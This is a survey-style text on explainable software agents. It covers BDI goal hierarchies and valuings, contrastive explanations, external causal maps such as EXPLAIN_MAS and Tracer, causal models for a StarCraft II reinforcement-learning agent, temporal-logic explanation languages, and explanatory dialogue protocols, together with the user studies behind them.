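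Beliefs and goals cannot explain every choice. For example, suppose an agent named Jo wants coffee and can get it in any of three places. The kitchen has bad free coffee, a colleague's office has good free coffee, and a shop has very good coffee that costs money. If Jo goes to the shop, the goal of getting coffee and the belief that Jo has money do not explain why Jo chose it over the other two. The explanation must also include Jo's preference for the shop.

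*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, fills this gap with valuings, a third kind of reason in Malle's theory. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its result. The designer labels each option in the goal hierarchy with its effects (here quality, cost and distance) and states which matter most. The agent uses these preferences to choose an option, and the explanation algorithm later reads them to explain the choice.

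For each choice leading to the action, the algorithm collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the failed conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference among any remaining options. If the colleague, Ann, is out, the explanation might be that Jo had money, that Ann was not in her office, and that Jo prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. If Jo walked to Ann's office before going to the shop and found that she had just left, the explanation would also include this failed attempt.

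In a first survey, 109 people ranked five explanations of a coffee choice. They preferred valuings combined with beliefs, and specific comparisons such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop", to the other three. Those three included the combination of goal and belief that Harbers had recommended ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room"). However, the participants already knew that the agent wanted coffee, which put the explanation that cited this goal at a disadvantage.

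*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different scenario, in which a phone assistant buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. The full explanation included the beliefs that no bicycle was available and that money was available. It also included a valuing, which was that the bus was the quickest option and speed mattered most to the user. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. The favourite explanation combined valuings and beliefs, and Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded that explanations with a single element are too short.

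Respondents liked an explanation less when it added that the assistant had to buy a ticket in order to let them take the bus. Only one of the five explanations contained an "in order to" link, and it was also the longest, so respondents may have objected to its length instead.

Adding valuings makes long explanations longer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens them by keeping only the elements that distinguish the agent's choice from the alternative named in the question. Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen coffee machine. A full explanation has six elements, including Ann's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the question is why the agent took its own card *instead of* a colleague's, only two elements matter, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The others would have been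 the same with the colleague's card. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated hierarchies, full explanations grew with the complexity of the decision, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten elements.

The filter can remove too much if the agent guesses the alternative wrongly. In one scenario, a robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Its explanation omitted that the pancake was ready to turn, and people preferred the full version. This study analysed 104 responses, and preferences were mixed across its six scenarios. People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the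 system had acted correctly than those who received none.

### The same behaviour from different hierarchies

All these methods depend on how the designer arranged the goals. Suppose a firefighter clears people out of a house, shuts off the gas and then sprays the fire. One designer might make shutting off the gas the last step of "make people safe", while another makes it the first step of "put out the fire". Both firefighters perform the same actions in the same order, but the first explains shutting off the gas by people's safety and the second by the fire.

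Harbers and colleagues used a similar case to warn designers to structure an agent's goals carefully, even when the structure has no visible effect. Both firefighters' explanations correctly describe the programs that produced them, but the programs would behave differently if one goal no longer applied. If the fire went out by itself, the first firefighter would still shut off the gas and the second might not. Watching a single mission would not reveal this difference, so testers who check only the behaviour could approve a goal hierarchy that gives trainees the wrong reason for an action.

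Goals also need meaningful names. A name like "Complete phase two" may help organise a program, but it doesn't help a trainee understand the agent's actions. Many conditions of "all" and "seq" actions only track progress, such as whether the previous step is finished. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding background beliefs to such actions as extra conditions. The agent always holds these beliefs, so they never change what it does, but it can cite them to give more informative explanations.

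This suggestion weakens the original argument for the method. The designer added the belief for the sake of the explanation, and it has never changed a decision, although it is formally a reason because the program would not act without it. Winikoff also criticizes Harbers's types for being fixed patterns for picking items out of a tree rather than a general algorithm. A general algorithm would select reasons more systematically, but it would still depend on the goals and conditions the designer wrote.

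### Robots that explain surprising actions

The earlier studies assumed that someone had already asked for an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also investigated when a household robot should offer one. They gave 33 people from academic institutions a picture of a robot in a kitchen and written descriptions of unexpected things it did. In one example, a user asks the robot to put used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first.

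The more an action surprised people, the more often they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. Someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation at one level would have about a 77% chance at the next.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
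|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

The very low rating for goals seems to contradict Kaptein's experiment, but the goals were different. Listeners learned something about the robot's purpose from its goal of teaching Jimmy to cope with low blood sugar. Someone who has already read that the robot is clearing away cups learns nothing from hearing that it wants to. The coffee survey had the same problem. These results suggest that the choice between beliefs and goals matters less than whether the explanation tells the listener something new. None of the studies varied the listener's knowledge while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a conjecture.

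Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms, one of which determines when the robot explains an action. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a user would expect to come next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so that it won't explain the same pair of actions again. A robot that starts with empty lists explains every pair once. It can keep separate lists for different users, since someone who gave the order will expect things that a visitor will not.

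The other algorithm chooses the content. It gathers the conditions of the current plan and of all the plans above it, then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions. In the kitchen example, the conditions are that the cup is used, the dishwasher is closed and the robot's hands are empty. Opening the dishwasher is the first action that changes one of them. The robot can explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open it, because the door is closed and its hands are still empty.

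The researchers ran both algorithms in a simulated household but did not test the explanations on users. The lists contain only pairs of actions, so a robot could give no explanation when a familiar pair occurs in a situation where it makes no sense to the user. The second algorithm also reports every condition up the hierarchy, so in a complicated task its output could resemble the long lists of beliefs that participants found less useful.

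### Explaining the plans that ran

A goal hierarchy shows what an agent could do, but an agent may carry out the same plan many times in different circumstances. For example, a cleaning robot checks one spot after another and picks up rubbish wherever it finds some. An explanation that does not distinguish between these occasions might include both the claim that there was rubbish and the claim that there was none.

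In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues build explanations from the plans the agent executed. As the agent runs, it sends its beliefs, goals, plans and actions to a separate explanation program, which timestamps each one. When someone asks about an action, the program finds the plan that contained it and the plans that led to that plan. It collects these plans' goals and conditions, along with the conditions that ruled out other plans at the time. If the agent did not perform the action at the time in question, the program gives no reasons for it.

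The cleaning robot's answer about picking up rubbish at time 2 included five goals and three conditions. At time 1 there was no rubbish, so the robot moved on to the next spot and continued checking. At time 2 there was rubbish, which ruled out moving on and triggered the plan for taking it to the bin. The conditions appear contradictory, but the times in the answer show that they held at different moments.

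The system uses the agent programming language Jason, which normally tries plans in the order in which the programmer listed them and takes the first whose condition holds. Saying that the agent "preferred" that plan might therefore imply a comparison it never made. Winikoff and colleagues instead have the explanation cite the failed conditions of earlier plans, and mention a preference only when the program has separate information about one.

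AgentSpeaX is still a prototype. Its developers translated the cleaning robot's record into the explanation program's format by hand and did not test the explanations on users. The method requires each action to appear in only one plan, or to have a different name in each, and it only partly covers plans that start when a belief changes. If an action's preconditions are unknown, the program leaves them out, which makes the explanation less complete but not wrong.

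Eight dated items may help a programmer looking for a fault, but the navy instructors never used more than two. The developers address this by applying Winikoff's contrastive filter to the executed plans. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, similarly uses an agent's record and the conditions of its plans to explain why the agent did one thing rather than another.

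## Causal maps built by an outside observer

A BDI agent can report the beliefs and goals behind an action, but these may come from another agent. For example, an ambulance agent that drives to a school in a rescue simulation can report that it received a request, but it may have no information about why the other agent sent it. To explain such requests, some researchers used an external explainer, a separate program that observes all the agents. It records these observations as a causal map, with arrows from causes to effects.

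Causal maps are older than software agents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and others used them in the 1970s to study how political leaders reasoned.

### Working out a total effect

In the classic kind of map, the nodes are quantities that can rise or fall, and each arrow has a sign. A plus sign means that an increase in the first quantity raises the second, and a minus sign means that it lowers it. An emergency dispatcher might have a map with four arrows:

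| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances sent | Waiting time | − |
| Ambulances sent | Traffic on the access road | + |
| Traffic on the access road | Waiting time | + |
| Waiting time | Survivors | − |

We find an indirect effect by multiplying the signs along the path. Sending more ambulances shortens the wait, and a shorter wait means more survivors, so this path is positive (− × − = +). But more ambulances also mean more traffic, which lengthens the wait and leaves fewer survivors, so that path is negative (+ × + × − = −).

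The total effect combines all the paths. If all the paths have the same sign, the total has that sign too. Here the signs differ, so the total effect of ambulances on survivors is ambiguous. Knowing the size of each effect could resolve this. If one more ambulance cut the wait by six minutes and its effect on traffic added two, the wait would fall by four minutes. A map that contains only signs does not give these sizes, but it shows which two effects to measure.

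### Maps of what agents believe

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Brahim Chaib-draa brought causal maps into research on multi-agent systems. The abstract of a talk by Chaib-draa at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists four uses for these maps: predicting how agents will respond to events, explaining what they did, making decisions in a distributed system, and comparing the agents' own causal views.

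As an example of the last of these, a second dispatcher might have a map that leaves out traffic. This dispatcher expects that sending more ambulances will save more lives, while the first is unsure. By comparing their maps, they can see that they disagree about traffic and check the road instead of arguing about how many ambulances to send. Chaib-draa considered such comparisons important for coordination and resolving conflicts.

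In *Causal maps* (2002), Chaib-draa objected that the classic maps relied on intuition and ad hoc rules, and that their basic concepts had no precise meaning. The paper proposed a formal model in relation algebra, the mathematics of combining relations, and a program called CM-RELVIEW to do the calculations.

A simplified version shows the idea. Let P be the set of all pairs in which the first item promotes the second, and N the set of pairs in which the first hinders the second. We can compose two such sets by joining pairs that share a middle item. The pairs (ambulances, waiting time) and (waiting time, survivors) are both in N, so composing N with itself gives the pair (ambulances, survivors). For paths of two arrows, the rules are:

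- Positive effects: P composed with P, or N composed with N.
- Negative effects: P composed with N, or N composed with P.

Repeating the composition covers longer paths. If a pair appears among both the positive and the negative effects, its total effect is ambiguous. A program can apply these rules to maps too large to work out by hand, and everyone who starts from the same map will get the same answer.

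These maps represent beliefs about ambulances in general. Explaining why one ambulance left its station at a particular moment requires a map of events.

### The case for observing from outside

Aroua Hedhili Sbaï, Wided Lejouad Chaari and Khaled Ghédira developed such a map at the University of Manouba in Tunisia. Their paper *Causal Maps for Explanation in Multi-Agent System* describes a planned explainer with three steps: observation, modelling and explanation. *Extended causal map for reasoning explanation in multi-agent systems* (Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari, 2013) aims to tell users how the agents reached a solution, and how and when they interacted.

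Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari (2015), in *EXPLAIN_MAS*, give two reasons for not making agents explain themselves. Self-explanation has to be designed in from the start, so it doesn't help someone who already has a working system. It also takes computing power away from each agent's main task. Existing tools that kept explanation separate didn't solve the problem, because they depended on a particular application or development platform. The methods of expert systems didn't transfer directly, because an expert system doesn't consist of many programs that run in parallel and influence one another.

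The argument about existing systems is stronger than the one about computing power. Adding explanations to the finished Army training simulations had required a lot of rebuilding, which an outside observer might avoid. The argument about computing power needs measurements, which Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari do not give. Debrief, their example of self-explanation, did most of its processing after the mission.

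### How EXPLAIN_MAS draws its map

EXPLAIN_MAS observes agents through aspect-oriented programming, which inserts extra code at chosen points in a program without editing its source code. For example, the extra code might run every time an agent calls the procedure for sending a message. The inserted code uses computing time, and someone has to specify which procedures count as actions. The tool that inserts the code, AspectWerkz, works only with Java programs.

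For each agent at each moment, the observer stores a record with four entries: Knowledge, Action, Goal and Relation (KAGR). Suppose a scout agent finds a casualty and asks an ambulance agent for help. The records might look like this:

| Agent and time | Knowledge | Action | Goal | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout, time 1 | Nobody has searched the school | Search the school | Find casualties | None |
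| Scout, time 2 | A casualty there cannot walk | Ask for an ambulance | Get the casualty to hospital | Request to Ambulance |
| Ambulance, time 3 | Scout needs transport at the school | Drive to the school | Collect the casualty | Request from Scout |

Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari consider these records insufficient as an explanation, because nothing connects the entries. EXPLAIN_MAS therefore builds an extended causal map, which adds the connections at four levels:

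- The temporal level puts whole records in order. Scout searched, then asked for help, and then Ambulance drove off.
- The horizontal level links the entries within one record. Scout asked for an ambulance because it knew that the casualty could not walk and it had the goal of getting the casualty to hospital.
- The internal vertical level links records of the same agent at different times, connecting its actions to the goals they satisfied. Scout's search at time 1 achieved its goal of finding casualties, which led to the request at time 2.
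- The external vertical level links records of different agents through their messages. It uses the message's performative, the label that marks it as a request, a statement, a refusal or some other type. Scout's request at time 2 is connected to Ambulance's new goal at time 3.

A user who asks why Ambulance left can now follow the arrows backwards through a chain that neither agent's own record contains in full. Ambulance drove to the school to collect a casualty because Scout had requested transport. Scout had requested it because the casualty could not walk, which Scout had found out by searching the building.

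The map grows with every action of every agent and soon becomes too large to read as a picture. EXPLAIN_MAS therefore translates it into logical statements in a language called CAUMEL, and an on-screen narrator agent reports the explanation.

### An earlier tool for programmers

Dung Lam and Suzanne Barber at the University of Texas developed the separate approach that Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari criticised. Lam and Barber (2006) point out in *Automated Interpretation of Agent Behaviour* that programmers who wanted to understand a system of agents had to read through its log files themselves. Lam and Barber (2005) describe Tracer, a tool that turns such logs into a graph, in *Debugging Agent Behavior in an Implemented Agent System*.

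Tracer requires more manual work than EXPLAIN_MAS. Someone has to add a logging command to the source code wherever an agent changes a belief, goal or intention, performs an action, or sends or receives a message. That person does not need detailed knowledge of the program. In the demonstration, the person who added the commands did not know the code well and asked its developer only general questions.

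Tracer then uses rules to link the log entries. If a belief follows a message with the same subject and value, Tracer infers that the message affected the belief. If an intention lists the subject of an earlier belief, it infers that the belief influenced the intention. For each new entry, the program searches backwards for the most recent entry that fits a rule.

Lam and Barber tested Tracer on three agents that flew simulated unmanned aircraft and tracked 15 moving targets. One agent, Bot15, set off for target 13 at time 14. The graph traced this flight to an intention that Bot15 had formed at time 2, before it received any messages. Someone reading the log in order might have attributed the flight to the several messages about the other agents' plans that Bot15 received between times 3 and 5.

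A fault was also visible in the log without the graph. Agents sometimes scanned for targets twice in one time step, although the simulation provided only one new scan per step. The developer explained that the simulation was running faster than the agents, which scanned twice to make up for scans they had missed.

Tracer was less tied to one platform than Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari's criticism suggests. It accepted logs from Java and Lisp programs, and seven of its ten rules were general, while the other three applied only to the aircraft. Lam's doctoral work also influenced *BDI Tracer*, a tool in the Jadex platform for BDI agents.

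### Causes or only sequence

In *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents*, Madumal (2019) offers a standard for judging these links, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns which events go together, intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactual reasoning concerns what would have happened if things had been different. Madumal argues that only counterfactual reasoning can answer why one event occurred instead of another.

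By this standard, the temporal level of EXPLAIN_MAS shows only the order of events. One of Tracer's rules for the aircraft has the same weakness. When an agent ranks its targets twice, the rule links every belief formed in between to the second ranking. If the agent received ten reports and only one altered its ranking, the graph would still show all ten as influences.

Links based on goals and knowledge can be better, depending on the agent. If a BDI agent's program consulted a stored belief when it chose a plan, and the observer recorded that belief, the link is as good as the agent's own report. But a reactive agent may have no stored goal to record. Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari say their system works with any type of agent, yet do not explain how it would fill in the Goal entry for an agent without goals.

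Messages provide more evidence of causation than time order alone, because they have a sender, a recipient and content that may match what the recipient did next. An observer can still infer the wrong cause from them. Suppose a police agent had already told Ambulance about the casualty, and Ambulance was about to leave when Scout's request arrived. The map would link the request to the journey, though Ambulance would have gone anyway. An observer could discover this by rerunning the simulation without the request, as Debrief did with its pilot's decisions, but EXPLAIN_MAS does not run such tests.

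If either message alone would have been enough, such a test could rule out both, just as Debrief could miss redundant reasons. The map would include both, so it is useful as a list of possible causes, but someone still has to test them.

There is little evidence that EXPLAIN_MAS works. Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari showed that it could produce maps and logical statements while SimGenis, a simulation of a large-scale emergency rescue, was running. They did not compare the links in the maps with known causes, measure how much the observer slowed the simulation, or test the explanations with users. No later evaluation seems to exist. On dblp's *Aroua Hedhili Sbaï* page, which lists publications up to April 2024, the papers on explaining agents date from 2012 to 2015, and a 2024 paper on explanation is about a language model.

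### A causal model that can answer "why not?"

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used a causal graph that supports counterfactual questions and tested it on people. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train armies and attack each other. The agent had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, so it had no explicit beliefs or goals to report.

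A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from the others. Madumal and colleagues extend this into an action influence model, which has a separate equation for each action that can affect a variable. For example, the size of the agent's army depends on its supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains new units.

The researchers drew the arrows between variables by hand. The program then learned the equations from the agent's experience during training, using regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program leaves out the middle.

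Suppose a player asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. In the researchers' example, the agent has one depot and two barracks. The program uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, and finds that the agent would have had three depots. It compares these conditions with the agent's actual situation and mentions only the differences. It answers that a supply depot was more desirable because the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

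Madumal and colleagues first checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II with the simplest type of regression. In five other standard test problems, accuracy ranged from about 56% to 86%. Accuracy was lowest for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method could not handle properly.

The user study had 120 participants in four equal groups. Each person watched five 15-second clips of the game, and those in the three groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

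| Explanations received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group with the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that heard only about relevant variables (p = 0.034). It scored 2.4 points higher than the group with no explanations, or a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the game had learned very little about the agent. The group with detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either comparison group.

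Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those about relevant variables. They did not trust the agent significantly more. Madumal attributes this to the short time participants spent with the agent, though Madumal and colleagues also say it may not have been a trustworthy player.

These results are much better evidence than a demonstration, but they measure how well people could predict the agent, not whether the explanations gave its real reasons. The action influence model represents how actions affect the game, not how the policy selects them. If a quirk of training had made the agent build depots whenever it had few workers, the program would still have explained each depot by its value for winning. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), addressed this gap by combining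 the causal chains with a decision tree that represents the agent's policy.

Madumal and colleagues acknowledged that the hand-drawn graph is a further limitation. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) adds that building such models automatically for large problems remains unsolved. Size matters because a full model has one equation for every combination of an action and a variable, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) explains. The StarCraft II agent had 4 actions and 9 variables, which makes 36 equations. Ten such agents that could all affect one another would have 40 actions and 90 variables, or 3,600 equations. Some later methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learn the graph from data and keep it sparse, with arrows only where one variable appears to affect another.

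## Languages and dialogues for explanations

Large causal maps are hard to read as pictures, so Hedhili Sbaï and Chaari translated theirs into logical statements. Long logs are also hard to read, and one remedy is an explanation language, a formal notation for stating, querying or exchanging explanations. Each statement has a fixed meaning, so a program can find the statements about one ambulance, check whether a general claim holds throughout the record, and translate the result into English.

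### CAUMEL

*Explanation language syntax for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hedhili, Chaari and Ghedira, 2013) described a language that used predicate (first-order) logic to interpret causal maps. *CAUMEL* (Hedhili Sbaï and Lejouad Chaari, 2014) presented a language for the same purpose based on temporal logic.

A predicate names a property or relation and the things it applies to, as in `request(scout, ambulance, transport)`. First-order logic can also make claims about "every agent" or "some agent". Temporal logic adds operators for time:

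| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next moment |
| F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true |

In the earlier rescue example, Scout asked for transport at time 2, and Ambulance had the goal of collecting the casualty at time 3. The notation below is illustrative and is not CAUMEL's own syntax. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the statement describes time 2:

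`request(scout, ambulance, transport) ∧ X goal(ambulance, collect_casualty)`

In English, this means that Scout asked Ambulance for transport, and at the next moment Ambulance had the goal of collecting the casualty. It gives only the order of events. To record the arrow in the map, the language needs another predicate, such as `causes`, that connects the request to the goal.

The same notation can express general claims, such as `G (request(x, ambulance, transport) → F reach(ambulance, x))`, which means that whenever any agent x asks for transport, Ambulance eventually reaches it. If the claim is false, a program can find the unanswered request, which would be hard to spot in a large picture.

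Such a check compares statements only with the map. If the observer wrongly linked Scout's request to a journey that Ambulance was about to make anyway, the translation would turn this mistake into a precise predicate. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) uses a stricter notion of cause, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. Its language combines operators for time, knowledge and causes, and designers can use it to check formal requirements about what a system explains.

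Temporal logic can also express the user's question. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, the user specifies a sequence of tasks for several agents. The program translates the sequence into a formula and checks whether the tasks are feasible in that order under the agents' policies.

### Answering questions from a log

Several researchers, and an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE, have called for robots to have a "why did you do that?" button. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted debugging tools to build a prototype in 2019 for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. Earlier work on those tools had found that a log of changes in the agent's beliefs and goals is enough to reconstruct its state at any point, and slows the agent much less than saving the full state at every step.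 Koeman and colleagues also logged how the agent selected plans and intentions.

Suppose the delivery robot used this system and someone asked why it drove to the ramp. The program would search backwards through the log for the last time the robot selected a plan containing that action, and find the Ramp plan. It would then look up why the robot selected that plan. The robot had the goal of getting to the second floor, and it believed that the lift was broken and the ramp was clear. The answer stops there by default, but the user can click on a belief to see where it came from. A robot may switch between several intentions, so the log gives each one a number. Without these numbers, the program might cite a step from an unrelated task that the robot carried out in between.

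The raw answer consists of predicates. To make it readable, the developers write a predicate dictionary, which gives an English phrase for each predicate. For example, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". The researchers wrote such a dictionary for an unmanned aircraft that chooses a route between the legs of an oil rig, based on the wind and the aircraft's tolerance for risk. It translates `enactRoute(route2, t2)` as "enact route2 with target t2", which an outsider would still find obscure.

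The aircraft program's developers thought its explanations would be useful to the intended users, experts in unmanned aircraft and offshore inspection, but no such users tested them. The prototype also could not answer "why not" questions. When Koeman and colleagues applied the logging to a second programming language without adapting the wording, the logs recorded the key events but were harder to read. The logging therefore transfers more easily than the wording, which needs manual work for each application. A mistaken dictionary entry would turn an accurate log into a false sentence.

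### Justifying a choice by rules

A log shows how an agent reached a decision, but a user may want to know whether the decision complied with a rule. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, studied a simulated shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it is able to walk out with goods it has not paid for. It has two rules, which apply to each object o:

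- `G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`: never leave the store holding something you have not bought (¬ means "not").
- `F (leave ∧ holding(o))`: leave the store holding everything.

The robot counts the objects for which each rule fails. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so no number of extra purchases can justify one theft. Four of the robot's options compare as follows:

| Option | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
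|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The first two options are equally good, and the robot buys the glasses. To answer a "why" question, the program looks for a course of action in which the fact in question would have been different, and compares it with what the robot did. There are four possible replies:

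- The question rests on a mistake. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
- There was no alternative. The robot could not have bought everything.
- An alternative was equally good. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have avoided this without breaking more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes buying the watch.
- An alternative was worse. The robot could have left with everything, but only by stealing.

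The paper calls these answers justifications, but the rules they cite did determine what the robot could choose. The program constructs the alternative only after the user asks, so the robot may not have considered that alternative in the store.

The program also has to put formulas into English. For the rule against stealing, it moves the "not" to the front, which changes "always not" into "not eventually". It makes the action, leaving, the main verb and attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which". It then drops "eventually", since English usually leaves it unstated. The robot then says that it does not leave the store while holding anything which it has not bought. This method works only for formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" and a simple list of conditions. Kasenberg and colleagues doubted that every formula in their language could be put into coherent English.

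They tested the wording on 89 people, who each read five transcripts. One group received the full explanations. Another received the same content with the formulas translated literally, such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing". A third received vague replies in good English, such as a statement that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

Compared with the other two groups, people who read the full explanations found the robot easier to understand and agreed more strongly that they knew how it made decisions. They also trusted it more to obey norms than people who read literal translations did (p = 0.004). The difference in trust between them and the group given vague replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), although the paper's discussion counts it as a confirmed prediction. The literal translations did no better than the vague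 replies on any measure. Precise content seems to have helped readers little unless it was in normal English, but participants only rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what the robot would do.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), describes a system that lets users change the robot's rules as well as ask about them. Users can add a rule with a sentence beginning "you must", or explore what would have happened under a different rule with one beginning "suppose". This is possible because the system translates each sentence into a formula in the formal language, which the robot's planner can use directly.

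### Dialogues with rules

In the shopping robot's dialogues, only the user asks questions. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) extends a system by the philosopher Douglas Walton and sets out rules for both the explainer and the listener. The explainer begins with a statement that both accept, such as "coal is black". When the listener asks for an explanation, the explainer must offer one or admit it has none. The listener can then declare they understand, or point out what they do not understand and ask about it.

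The system keeps a list of everything the listener has asked about and not yet understood. The explainer may not use anything on this list to explain something else, which prevents circular explanations. A second list records what the explainer has asserted, which exposes contradictions. The listener may not ask for an explanation they already have, or take back a statement that they understand. If the explainer has a finite stock of explanations, the dialogue must end, and it counts as successful if the first list is then empty.

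Listeners may also doubt an explanation that they understand. The explanation in the coal example includes the claim that the earth is more than a million years old. A listener who finds this implausible can switch to an argument, in which the explainer has to defend the claim. If the explainer wins, the dialogue about coal resumes and the system removes the disputed claim from the list of things not understood. The system therefore treats agreement as understanding, but someone can concede that the earth is old without seeing what its age has to do with the colour of coal. Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that an empty list cannot prove that the listener understood, and they did not test the system on people.

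*Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) uses dialogue to find where two accounts of the same events diverge. Each participant has their own version of the agent's plans and of what happened. In the paper's example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a final location and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and a person asks why it did not make the second move at time 17.

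The rover asks in return why the person expected it to move. The person replies that a plan for the move should have applied at time 16, and lists its three conditions:

| Condition | The person's account | The rover's account |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True from time 14 to 16 | Agrees |
| It has the goal of reaching the final location | True from time 11 to 16 | Agrees |
| The terrain is safe | True from time 6 to 16 | False from time 15 |

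The person then asks why the terrain was no longer safe, and the rover answers that it perceived this at time 15. The dialogue ends there because the perception came from outside the program, so the program contains no further reason for it. The person now knows which assumption was wrong without having to hear the rover's whole history.

A dialogue can also end when it emerges that one side doesn't know about a plan, or that the two sides rank the plans differently. The longer version of the paper, Dennis and Oren (2022), includes an example in which a robot inspects barrels when a person expected it to inspect a wall. The person thought the wall had priority, but the robot's program ranked the two tasks equally. The robot learns of this difference through the dialogue, but the dialogue has no move for telling the person.

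Dennis and Oren proved that if two accounts disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a perception, a missing plan or a difference in priority. But many of the dialogues their program generated contained digressions, and for publication they picked examples that made intuitive sense. To shorten the dialogues, they proposed that each side ask "why" only about things it disagrees with.

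The proof assumes that both sides remember everything and apply the agent's rules correctly, which people often don't. Both speakers in the published dialogues were software agents, although one was labelled "human". The results show that the method can locate a disagreement between two complete records, but not whether a person could take part successfully.

### Agents that explain to other agents

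In *Not just for humans* (2020), Omicini argued that software agents should explain themselves to one another as a normal part of their communication. Omicini defined explanation as representing the same object in another form, as when a mathematics teacher explains a curve by drawing the graph of an equation. This definition does not depend on whether the listener understands, so the listener does not have to be human.

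One of Omicini's examples is a legal system with two kinds of agent. Some are trained by deep learning on databases of past cases, and others reason with a formal version of the law. A standard communication language gives them a shared syntax and vocabulary, but if a trained agent sends only its conclusion, a reasoning agent has no grounds to examine. If the trained agent restated its grounds as rules and facts, the reasoning agent could check whether the conclusion followed from them.

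Omicini compares this with people who have an intuition and then make up a rational explanation to share it. The comparison suggests a weakness in the proposal. The logical agent could confirm that the argument was valid, but not that the other agent had used it to reach its conclusion. Checking validity may be enough if the agents only need to agree on a sound decision. But if one agent has to predict what the other will do next, a made-up argument could mislead it.

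In *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (2023), Ciatto, Magnini, Omicini and two colleagues later presented a protocol for such exchanges and PyXMas, a software library that implements it. The protocol defines two roles, explainer and explainee, and 13 types of message. Suppose an explainee asks for a dinner recipe and the explainer recommends lentil soup. The explainee can accept it, send a Why message, or send a WhyNot message that names an alternative, such as an omelette. If the omelette is also admissible, the explainer compares the two recipes. Otherwise, it explains why the omelette is not admissible. The explainee can reply that an explanation is unclear, or that the recipe conflicts with a personal need, such as an allergy, which the explainer should remember.

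In an earlier protocol for recipes, every recommendation came with an explanation. Ciatto and colleagues' protocol provides one only on request, because unwanted explanations give users more to read and think about. The explainee is usually a person, but a software agent can be either the explainer or the explainee. The protocol fixes the order of messages but leaves the form of explanations to each developer. Two agents from different developers could therefore exchange Why messages correctly but be unable to interpret the answers, unless they also shared a language for the content.

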